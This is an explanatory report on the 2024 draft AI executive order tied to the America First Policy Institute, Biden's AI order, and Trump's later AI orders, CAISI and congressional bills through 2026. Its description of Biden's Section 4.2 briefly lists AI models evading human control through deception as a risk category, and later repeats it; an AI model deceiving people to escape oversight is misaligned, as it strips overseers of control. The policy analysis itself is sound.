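# The 2024 draft AI executive order linked to the America First Policy Institute

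## What the draft proposed and who was behind it

In July 2024, four months before the US presidential election, allies of Donald Trump were drafting an executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) for a possible second Trump term. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke. Nobody has published the text. Washington Post reporters saw a copy, and the public knows about the draft only from their article, *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024). The article, published in the week of the Republican National Convention, linked the draft to the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that former Trump officials founded in 2021.

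### The known contents

The Washington Post reported that the draft would launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology, order an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and create "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and secure AI systems from foreign adversaries. One section was titled "Make America First in AI".

The Manhattan Project was the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs in the Second World War. Politicians and engineers have since used the name for almost any large, urgent, state-funded technology effort, so readers can learn little from the name alone about what the drafters wanted to build.

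The dozen words in quotation marks are the only part of the draft's text that is public. The rest is reporters' paraphrase: that there would be several military projects, that the review would start at once, and that the agencies would guard against foreign adversaries. The reporters had the document, and there is no particular reason to doubt their summary, but its exact wording may not reflect the draft's. The line under the article's headline describes a plan to "roll back" burdensome regulations, while the article itself describes a review of them, which may end in repeal or leave most rules in place.

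Retellings made small changes. The headline of Business Insider's *Trump's allies are working on a plan to create 'Manhattan Projects'* (2024) put the projects in "AI military tech", where the original article had only "military technology". The added "AI" is a guess, though a natural one for an order about AI.

The gaps are large:

- **The projects.** Their number, subjects, budgets and lead departments are all unknown. They could have concerned autonomous weapons, computing centres, intelligence analysis or something else.
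- **The review.** It is unclear which official would have run it, by what deadline, and which rules the drafters had in mind. Nor is it known whether the draft contained a clause revoking President Joe Biden's own AI order.
- **The agencies.** "Industry-led" could describe a government office with company executives on its board, a private standards body with federal backing, or a consortium of AI developers. The difference matters, because a president can set up offices and committees under existing law but needs Congress for new legal powers and for money.
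- **The authors.** No name has come out, and it is not known whether Trump had seen the text.

No fuller version appears to have surfaced since.

### The evidence on authorship

The link to AFPI rests on one unnamed source, whom The Washington Post described as familiar with the matter. The source said that AFPI employees had been involved in the effort. The Post did not report how many were involved, who they were, or what they contributed.

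AFPI's spokeswoman, Hilton Beckham, replied that the document did not represent the organisation's "official position". She said that AFPI did not coordinate with any candidate or campaign, and that the document was an example of the thousands of policy ideas AFPI received each month from around the country. The Trump campaign sent a link to a 2023 blog post, according to which "no aspect of future presidential staffing or policy announcements should be deemed official" unless it came from Trump or an authorised member of his campaign.

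Neither reply flatly contradicts the anonymous source. Beckham did not dispute that the document was genuine, and the statement the newspaper printed contains no denial that employees had worked on it. She described it as an idea that AFPI had received, which suggests that it came from outside. That fits poorly with the source's account, although staff can work on a text that someone else sent in. The campaign's answer predates the news it was answering and covered every outside plan, so it gives no specific information about this one.

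"AFPI's draft" is shorthand. The evidence supports only the claim that some AFPI employees were involved in some role, alongside people whose affiliations are unknown. The original headline credited "Trump allies", a wider group, but within days Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, reported that AFPI was drafting the order.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) later published its own position on AI, the *America First AI Agenda* (2025). Like the draft, the agenda opposes heavy regulation and expresses concern about foreign adversaries, and it calls for a "crash program" to track AI projects in hostile countries. It mentions neither the 2024 draft nor any "Manhattan Projects". It asks for legal authority and funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which is a government office rather than an industry-led one.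 It also rejects "blind optimism" about AI without guardrails. The agenda came out sixteen months after the draft, and views may have changed in between, so it cannot show who wrote the draft. It is still a good reason not to treat the draft as a statement of what AFPI believes.

### AFPI and its transition work

*Inside the other think tank orbiting Trump world* (Waldman and Bravender, 2024) names three founders of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI): Linda McMahon, who ran the Small Business Administration under Trump; Larry Kudlow, his chief economic adviser; and Brooke Rollins, who also worked in the White House. *MAGA think tank's Trump transition plan goes 'further' than Project 2025*, Raw Story's summary of New York Times reporting, instead credits three wealthy Texans and dates the founding to the end of 2020. AFPI's revenue grew from almost $15 million in 2021 to $23 million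 in 2022, and it does not disclose its donors.

Much of the work of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) was preparation for a future administration. In June 2022 it began a transition project, with more than 30 teams writing plans to take control of federal departments and agencies. According to AFPI's *The America First Transition Project*, the institute had at one point begun drafting more than 50 executive orders and had another 100 in development. New York Times reporter Ken Bensinger said in KUOW's *How a little-known organization is poised to shape a second Trump administration* that by October 2024 it had nearly 300 orders ready for signature.

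An institute with that many draft orders could easily have had staff working on one about AI, so the anonymous source's account is plausible. The number of drafts also makes any single one weaker evidence of a new president's plans, since he could never have meant to sign them all unread. Sean Spicer, a former press secretary to Trump, told Waldman and Bravender that think tanks' agendas were like a restaurant menu, which the customer can choose from or walk out on.

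The obvious comparison for AFPI's work in 2024 was Project 2025, the plan for a second Trump term that the Heritage Foundation, an older conservative think tank, had coordinated with more than 100 other groups. Heritage published its proposals in a 900-page volume. Democrats read from it every night at their convention, and Trump said that he had "no idea who is behind it". AFPI's published agenda ran to about 250 pages and was far less specific, at least on energy, the subject that Waldman and Bravender examined most closely. AFPI kept its detailed transition plans quiet. Raw Story, citing the New York Times, quoted Heath Brown, a scholar of presidential transitions, who thought that AFPI understood better than Heritage that such work goes best in private.

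AFPI and Heritage differed mostly in manner. Both wanted to make career officials easier to fire, and AFPI went further, proposing to remove nearly all civil service protections. The Washington Post noted that Heritage's Project 2025 also included policies to spur American AI research and limit China's access to the technology.

AFPI's discretion helps explain why so little is known about the AI draft. It also kept the institute in favour with Trump. In August 2024, a month after Beckham said that AFPI did not coordinate with any campaign, Trump named McMahon co-chair of his transition team. Firstpost, citing Reuters, reported that before the inauguration Trump's aides were working from lists of draft orders that AFPI, Heritage and the Conservative Partnership Institute had supplied. It is not publicly known whether the AI draft was on those lists.

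### Biden's AI order

The draft offered an early look at what Republicans might put in place of Biden's AI order. Biden signed that order, the 36-page *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It set out eight principles, including safety, competition, support for workers, civil rights and privacy, and gave federal agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to guidance on how agencies may use AI in high-risk settings such as government benefits, and to a rule applying non-discrimination requirements to AI in health programmes.

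Section 4.2 of the order, the part that mattered most to AI companies, covered "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

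Any company developing such a model, or showing an intent to, had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training work, and how it protected that work from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are enough to run a copy), and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous or faulty behaviour.

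Section 4.2 required companies to report information to the government, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. It set no standard that models had to pass and did not require companies to get permission before releasing them. The Washington Post summarized this as subjecting the next generation of AI systems to safety testing, which makes the section sound stricter than it was.

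The legal basis for section 4.2 was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. The order's justification was that the country needed safe and reliable AI for national defence and to protect critical infrastructure. In January 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the administration was preparing to use the act to survey AI developers, according to *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a client note from the law firm Akin Gump. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued in a brief that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible production and supply-chain crises, and that Biden was turning it into a tool for regulating AI.

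Until the Commerce Department settled on a better test, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one step of computer arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The duty also covered computing clusters whose machines sat in one data centre, had fast enough connections between them, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

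Dividing the first number by the last gives a sense of scale. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations a second would reach 10^26 after 10^6 seconds:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

No real cluster sustains its theoretical maximum speed. At 40% of it, for example, the same training run would last about 29 days. The cluster would need 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of the best AI chips of the time. A single such chip would take more than 3,000 years to complete the run. The threshold was therefore aimed at the handful of companies that could afford a run of that size.

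As of July 2024, AI models may not yet have reached the reporting threshold in Biden's AI order. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, said in remarks that Transformer quoted that month, "I am not aware that we've yet hit that threshold," and added that the moment was just arriving. Some investors and start-ups were complaining at the time that the order burdened innovation. If Prabhakar was right, most of this rule's burden on model developers still lay ahead, though it already applied to planned training runs and large computing clusters.

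Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's AI executive order well before the draft became public. According to Defense One, Trump made the pledge at a rally in late 2023, where he also said he would ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. The party then included repeal in its 2024 platform, which a committee approved on 8 July and convention delegates adopted on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The Republican Party (2024) gave AI two sentences. It promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", which it said held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and offered "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" in its place.

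Repeal was therefore already settled party policy when the draft became news, and Trump carried it out on his first day back in office in January 2025. The draft also covered military projects, a wider review of AI rules and who should test AI models, none of which appeared in the platform's two sentences on AI. Elsewhere, the platform promised a missile defence shield over the whole country, a modernised military and general cuts to regulation.

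## How commentators read the draft in 2024

The Washington Post reported on the draft on 16 July 2024, a day after Trump chose J.D. Vance, a senator sceptical of AI regulation, as his running mate. Commentators had no text to read, and most gave the draft only a sentence or two in a wider account of what a second Trump term might mean for AI. Transformer summarised the main proposals without judging them.

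### Military AI and the race with China

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, discussed the draft in its *AI Safety Newsletter #39* under the heading "Trump allies push an AI race with China". In the same passage, it described Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the defence software company Palantir, as a rising power broker between Republicans and tech leaders. Helberg wanted the armed forces to use more AI from companies like Palantir and the United States to do more to hold back China's AI. The center concluded that a Trump administration would probably speed up the development of military AI.

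That forecast about the administration was based only partly on the draft. Trump's ties to Helberg and to Pentagon contractors were stronger evidence for it than the few known words of the draft.

The Center for AI Safety also argued that AI safety should stay bipartisan. It pointed out that Trump's administration restricted exports of advanced semiconductors to China in 2020, and that Biden's added its own restrictions in 2022 and tightened them in 2023. Many Republicans in Congress had also sponsored AI bills. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures said in Defense One's report that Biden's AI order had bipartisan support. Transformer quoted the Republican senator John Thune, who said that his party would "for sure" do something about AI if it won a majority.

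Both parties' support for export controls is weak evidence that they agree on AI safety, because they backed the controls largely to stay ahead of China. A politician can consistently support chip controls and oppose safety rules for American companies, and the known parts of the draft fit that combination.

As evidence of public opinion, the center cited a late June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favours "a more cautious path" in AI development. According to TIME, which published the results, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. On another question, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead, through strict safety rules and tests, to stop any country from creating a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build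 powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China.

The institute interviewed 1,040 people and gave a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. The margin for each party's voters would be wider, perhaps five points, which still leaves large majorities in both parties. The wording is a bigger problem. The careful option included a stated benefit, keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who cared mainly about national security had a reason to choose it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #72*, thought the questions in the institute's earlier surveys were slanted, "not egregiously, but not zero either". He added that nobody yet knew whether people cared enough about AI to change their votes.

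Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, published that issue a few days before the draft became public. He was responding to the Republican promise to repeal Biden's AI order, which he thought Trump opposed mainly because Biden had signed it. He concluded that if federal rules were about to disappear, states had more reason to pass their own, such as SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models.

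Other experts quoted that month also addressed repeal, not the draft. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, told TIME that scrapping the order would "feel like going back to ground zero". Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in the White House, summed up Trump's message on AI as "You're on your own".

### Self-regulation and Pentagon contractors

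Fast Company's *How Biden's AI policies pushed some Silicon Valley bigwigs toward Trump* was the most critical of the draft itself, saying that it "relies heavily on the AI industry to regulate itself" on the safety and security of its models. The only known basis for this is the phrase "industry-led", which leaves open whether the agencies' tests would have been voluntary or compulsory. The article also went beyond the Post's reporting when it said that former cabinet members were writing the order.

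The worry is still fair, because companies that help run the agency testing their products have an interest in easy tests. Much of the system was already voluntary, which partly answers the worry. Most leading AI companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share safety test information with governments, so TIME said ending Biden's reporting duty might have no immediate effect on national security. But a company can drop a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is when a legal duty would matter.

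The Washington Post wrote that more military spending on AI would probably benefit companies that already had Pentagon contracts. It named Palantir, the autonomous weapons maker Anduril, and Scale, which prepares data for training AI. Key executives at those companies had supported Trump and had close ties to his party. The day after the article appeared, the investor David Sacks posted a list of Trump's backers in the tech industry, which Fortune (2024) reproduced. The list included Helberg, Anduril's co-founder Palmer Luckey, and two of Palantir's founders, Peter Thiel and Joe Lonsdale.

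People close to Trump stood to gain from larger military AI budgets, but that does not show that any of their companies wrote the draft or asked for it. They would have gained from almost any such increase, whoever proposed it.

*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) was in effect a reply. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run one of the largest American venture capital firms, complained that the government favoured big incumbents over start-ups when buying for defence. They wanted new companies to rebuild the military industrial base around autonomy and AI. On that view, a contract for Anduril brings competition into a closed market. The argument is worth considering, but Andreessen and Horowitz were not neutral, since their firm had invested in Anduril.

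### The supporters' case

Andreessen and Horowitz made the fullest public case in July for the kind of deregulation that the draft promised, though they were not defending the draft itself. Their agenda came out on 5 July, and the podcast in which they endorsed Trump appeared on the same day as the Post's article. AI was only one of their reasons for endorsing him. According to Fortune, Andreessen called a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains "the final straw".

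Andreessen and Horowitz were mainly concerned about small companies. They wrote that large companies seek rules that protect their position and keep out new start-ups, which is known as regulatory capture. Biden's reporting requirement seemed a poor example of this, because its computing threshold was far beyond any start-up's budget. Fast Company quoted Andreessen's response that things which looked "very hard and expensive" were going to get "very cheap".

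His argument holds over a long enough period. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $3 million ten years later, and a fixed threshold would by then apply to start-ups. But Fast Company pointed out that the threshold was only a placeholder, which the Commerce Department could revise. The clause the magazine quoted dealt with foreign customers of cloud services, but the reporting clause gave the department a similar power. Supporters could reply that the department would also be free to leave the threshold unchanged.

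Andreessen also warned of "an OPEC of AI", a cartel like the oil exporters', and said the White House had told the pair it could classify whole areas of mathematics, as the government had once done with nuclear physics. Only the two of them have given this account, and Biden's order classified no mathematics. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) quoted Andreessen's warning of "tyranny far beyond anything even imagined by the Communists and Fascists" and called Biden's approach "incredibly light touch". Techdirt's description is more accurate, since the order required reports but not permission.

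Companies' positions on the order did not divide neatly by size. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that repeal would be good for innovators and complained of burdens on small businesses. The group would have had little reason to want repeal if the order had protected those members from competition. Fast Company noted that OpenAI, in which Andreessen and Horowitz's firm had invested, had by contrast called for stricter regulation.

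An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the pair opposed consumer protection because it threatened their investments. In a discussion that Tech Policy Press also published, the political scientist Henry Farrell described much of the agenda as "very straightforward lobbying", but he thought the two men believed what they were saying.

The supporters' other argument was competition with China. Szabo warned that over-regulation risked giving up America's technological lead. The NonZero Newsletter reported that Horowitz recalled Trump telling them at a dinner that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win". This argument counts against Biden's order only if the reporting duty would slow American companies enough to affect the competition, and neither Szabo nor the two investors estimated the delay.

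Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, described a different constraint. In an interview that Transformer quoted that week, he said the company's problem "has never been money, but the ban on high-end chips". His remark supports the case for export controls but has little bearing on whether American companies should report their safety tests.

### From military projects to a race for AGI

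The draft used "Manhattan Projects", in the plural, for military technology. In November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission used the name for a single, much more ambitious programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. The commission is a bipartisan congressional body that can only advise. Its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) describes its mandate as reporting to Congress on the security implications of trade with China.

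The commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, in the wording that The Washington Times (2024) quoted. This was the first of 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission proposed two ways of speeding up the work:

- **Contracts.** The executive branch would receive broad authority, with funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress usually provides money a year at a time, so longer contracts would make it easier for companies to finance large buildings and chip orders.
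- **Priority.** The defence secretary would give AI projects a "DX Rating" in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, whose full name appears in eWeek's *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*. DX is the system's highest grade. A supplier must fill a DX order before lower-rated and ordinary ones, so an AI project could move to the front of the queue for scarce equipment.

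The priority system is based on the Defense Production Act, the same law Biden had used to make AI developers report. In July, Defense One had reported that some Republicans and tech companies were trying to stop that use of the act. The commission now wanted to use the act to get AI companies their supplies sooner. Tong noted in the Reuters article *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission did not explain how the money should be invested.

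The comparison between AGI and the Manhattan Project was in use before the commission adopted it. In June 2024, a month before the draft became public, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on AGI. *IV. The Project*, one of the essays, predicted that around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would be asking whether they needed "an AGI Manhattan Project". The commission later formally recommended such a project to Congress.

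Helberg, whom the Center for AI Safety had discussed alongside the draft in July, was one of the commissioners and a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive. He told Reuters, in Tong's report, that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. No public evidence connects him with writing the draft. The conflict-of-interest criticism applies more directly to him than to the unknown drafters, since he advised a Pentagon contractor while publicly promoting a programme of long government contracts for AI companies. The proposal was not his alone, and in February 2025 the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, and another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, discussed it with Axios (2025).

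### The argument over the analogy

The main objection to an AGI Manhattan Project came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that an open race for AGI would invite sabotage or escalation by rivals. A government that expected a rival's AGI to bring lasting dominance would have a strong motive to stop the project before it succeeded. It would also have the means, because frontier models depend on large data centres that are hard to hide and vulnerable to cyber or physical attack. The wartime Manhattan Project had relied on secrecy, but if Congress openly funded a programme to win a race, rivals would know its purpose from the start.

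This objection is much weaker against the military projects in the draft, as far as anyone knows what they were. Better drones or faster intelligence analysis would worry China, but it could respond by building its own, as states usually do in an arms race. A rival has a strong motive for sabotage only when a project threatens to leave it permanently helpless. Some narrower military technologies might do that, such as a system that could reliably find another country's nuclear missile submarines. Since the subjects of the projects are unknown, nobody can rule out that one of them was a frontier model.

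Defenders of a race reply that American restraint would not stop China. Situational Awareness predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would launch a "formidable AGI effort" and infiltrate America's leading AI laboratories. If that is right, the United States faces sabotage and theft whether or not it declares a race, and a government project might at least be better guarded than a private company. But this argument assumes that China will race whatever America does, and a public American crash programme could help to push China into racing.

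Chessen and Martell, writing in Lawfare in April 2025, objected to the analogy on other grounds. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year, or roughly $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was a classified military effort with one intended use, the atomic bomb, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses. They thought AI needed a programme like Apollo, because a country would have to lead in many applications. The draft's plural "projects" partly avoids this criticism, since several programmes could cover several uses, but they would still have been military.

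The analogy also has a looser sense. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the idea as bringing public and private talent together around AI infrastructure, as the original project did for atomic research. A "Manhattan Project" in this sense doesn't have to be secret or a race for AGI, and the phrase may mean little more than that in the draft.

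## Regulation and model testing under Trump, 2025 to 2026

Between January 2025 and June 2026, Trump signed four executive orders that bear on the draft's two civilian proposals, a review of burdensome regulations and industry-led testing of AI models. The review began within days of his inauguration. No industry-led testing agency appears to exist, and the government still does its own model testing.

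### The review of regulations

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's actions. The AI order was 59th on the list, between one on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump justified the cancellations by citing diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, without mentioning AI.

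Revocation ended Biden's instructions to agencies, but not the rules and guidance that agencies had already issued under them. Three days later, Trump addressed those in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to "immediately review" everything agencies had done under Biden's order. If an action stood in the way of American "global AI dominance", the responsible agency had to suspend, revise or rescind it as far as the law allowed. Until it did, it had to grant every available exemption. The order gave the budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

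Executive Order 14179 is the signed order closest to the draft. With it, Trump ordered an immediate review in his first week, as the Washington Post had reported the draft would. But the two reviews seem to differ in scope. The Post mentioned no limit on which "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" the draft's review would cover. The review Trump ordered covered only agency actions under one revoked order, so it left out AI rules with a different legal basis.

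The White House set out a wider review of regulation in its AI action plan, published on 23 July 2025. Executive Order 14179 had given officials 180 days to write the plan. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), the budget office was to work with all agencies to revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". The White House science office would ask businesses and the public which federal regulations were holding AI back. The plan also called for a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, had begun under Biden, in case any placed undue burdens on AI.

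These were recommendations, though the repeal work rested on a general deregulation order that Trump had signed in January. Together, the plan and that order cover roughly what the Post had described in its article a year earlier.

### State laws

The Post's account of the draft did not mention state laws. The Action Plan recommended that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related money, but said that the federal government should not interfere with states' "prudent laws".

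Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 went much further. As the Federal Register (2025) printed it, the order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different state ones. It singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force AI models to produce false results. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump had to work indirectly:

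- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
- States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state rules.
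- Trump's advisers would prepare a proposal for Congress to override state AI laws, leaving alone those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

The White House unveiled a legislative framework in March 2026, according to its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in July 2024 that states would have more reason to pass their own AI laws once federal rules disappeared, which helps to explain why the administration turned its attention to state laws.

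### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The Trump administration kept the testing body it inherited from Biden instead of creating the draft's "industry-led" agencies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), CAISI would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI but would continue testing models and writing guidance. It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

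CAISI does much of what the draft's agencies were meant to do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. The Action Plan also gave it the task of checking Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

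The difference is that the government, not industry, runs CAISI. NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. Companies take part voluntarily. The Commerce Department also convenes the NIST AI Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that give advice and technical help. The Action Plan proposed using the consortium to develop better ways of measuring AI.

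### The order of June 2026

In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Sixteen months into Trump's term, the White House set up a program to test the most capable models before release. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traced the change to April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI began to take them seriously. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, so it matters which group gets access first.

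Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* concluded from this that even determined opponents of regulation will regulate AI once models are capable enough. The timing supports that explanation, at least for cyber risk. But "inevitable" is too strong, because Trump nearly abandoned the order.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May 2026, and the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against it overnight. Sacks reportedly called the text "just something doomers wanted". Trump cancelled the ceremony and told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

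Axios published the abandoned text, so, unlike the 2024 draft, it can be compared with what Trump signed on 2 June. Lennett found the two nearly identical. The main change he reported was that the government could have a new model up to 30 days before the developer's other partners, down from 90. The lobbyists seem to have shortened the review without changing what kind of review it is.

The signed version is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns the government's own cyber defences. It also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, through which agencies and companies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Section 3, on new AI models, gave officials 60 days to set up a four-step procedure. The deadline was 1 August 2026, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing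 AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, written by Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Latham & Watkins.

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model that it is still building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
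3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the company's secrets while it has access.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is for organisations that run critical infrastructure to strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not to the public, so officials might see a model well over a month before ordinary users do. The order makes 30 days the maximum and sets no minimum.

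Every step depends on the developer's agreement. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Some officials had earlier compared the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve medicines before they go on sale. According to Lennett, the May text also ruled out such a requirement. The clause limits what officials can do under this order, but it does not bind Congress or a later president.

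The new scheme is narrower than Biden's reporting duty, which also covered biological and chemical weapons and models that might evade human control. Transformer noted that the order does not explain what would happen if officials found a model too dangerous to release. But Biden's order used the amount of computing in a training run as a rough sign of danger, while Trump's calls for a direct test of what a model can do. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) called this a "sturdier foundation" and pointed out that a compulsory system would need such a test. The drawback is that nobody outside the government can check a classified threshold, whereas a company can calculate the computing for a training run in advance and outsiders can estimate it.

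Critics disagreed about whether the scheme was voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders accepted that it was and said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called voluntarism a "continuing fiction" and feared that officials would gain influence over much more than security. Transformer also expected companies to face immense pressure to comply. The order's text does not settle the dispute, because it neither penalizes refusal nor protects against informal pressure.

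Under the order, officials were to design the framework "with AI developers", which is the closest the executive branch has come to the draft's idea of industry-led evaluation. But the agencies set the test and the NSA applies it, which is close to the opposite of that idea. The order does not name CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only a consulting role.

### Federal law in December 2026

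Trump's June order relied on voluntary participation, leaving binding rules to Congress, which had passed no law regulating frontier models by early December 2026. Two days after he signed the order, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in the House. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described its most contested provision, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

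In July the two members introduced one part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In a press release on Capitol Releases, one supporter, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, hoped for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Private firms that test other firms' models would fit the term "industry-led" better than CAISI does. The resemblance to the draft is probably a coincidence, since the bill has a Democratic co-sponsor and came two years later.

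By December the proposals in Congress had become stricter. Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) described three major ones: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model's release, a requirement that Trump's order disclaims. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so they would not create the uniform national standard that Trump asked for in Executive Order 14365.

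Democrats won the November midterm elections and will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith et al. (2026) expected differences between states to persist but thought a federal standard and tougher oversight had become possible. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

### Evidence that the draft had influence

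The best evidence for a link between the 2024 draft and Trump's orders is a December 2024 Reuters report about think tanks' lists of draft orders, which Firstpost carried as *Trump plans 25 'big splash' orders on inauguration day* (2024). Stephen Miller, a long-time Trump aide, was coordinating the work, and people were drafting orders at Trump's base in Palm Beach and at think tanks in Washington. An AFPI text therefore had a real way to reach the president. But the orders Reuters described concerned immigration, energy, schools and diversity policies, and the report did not mention AI.

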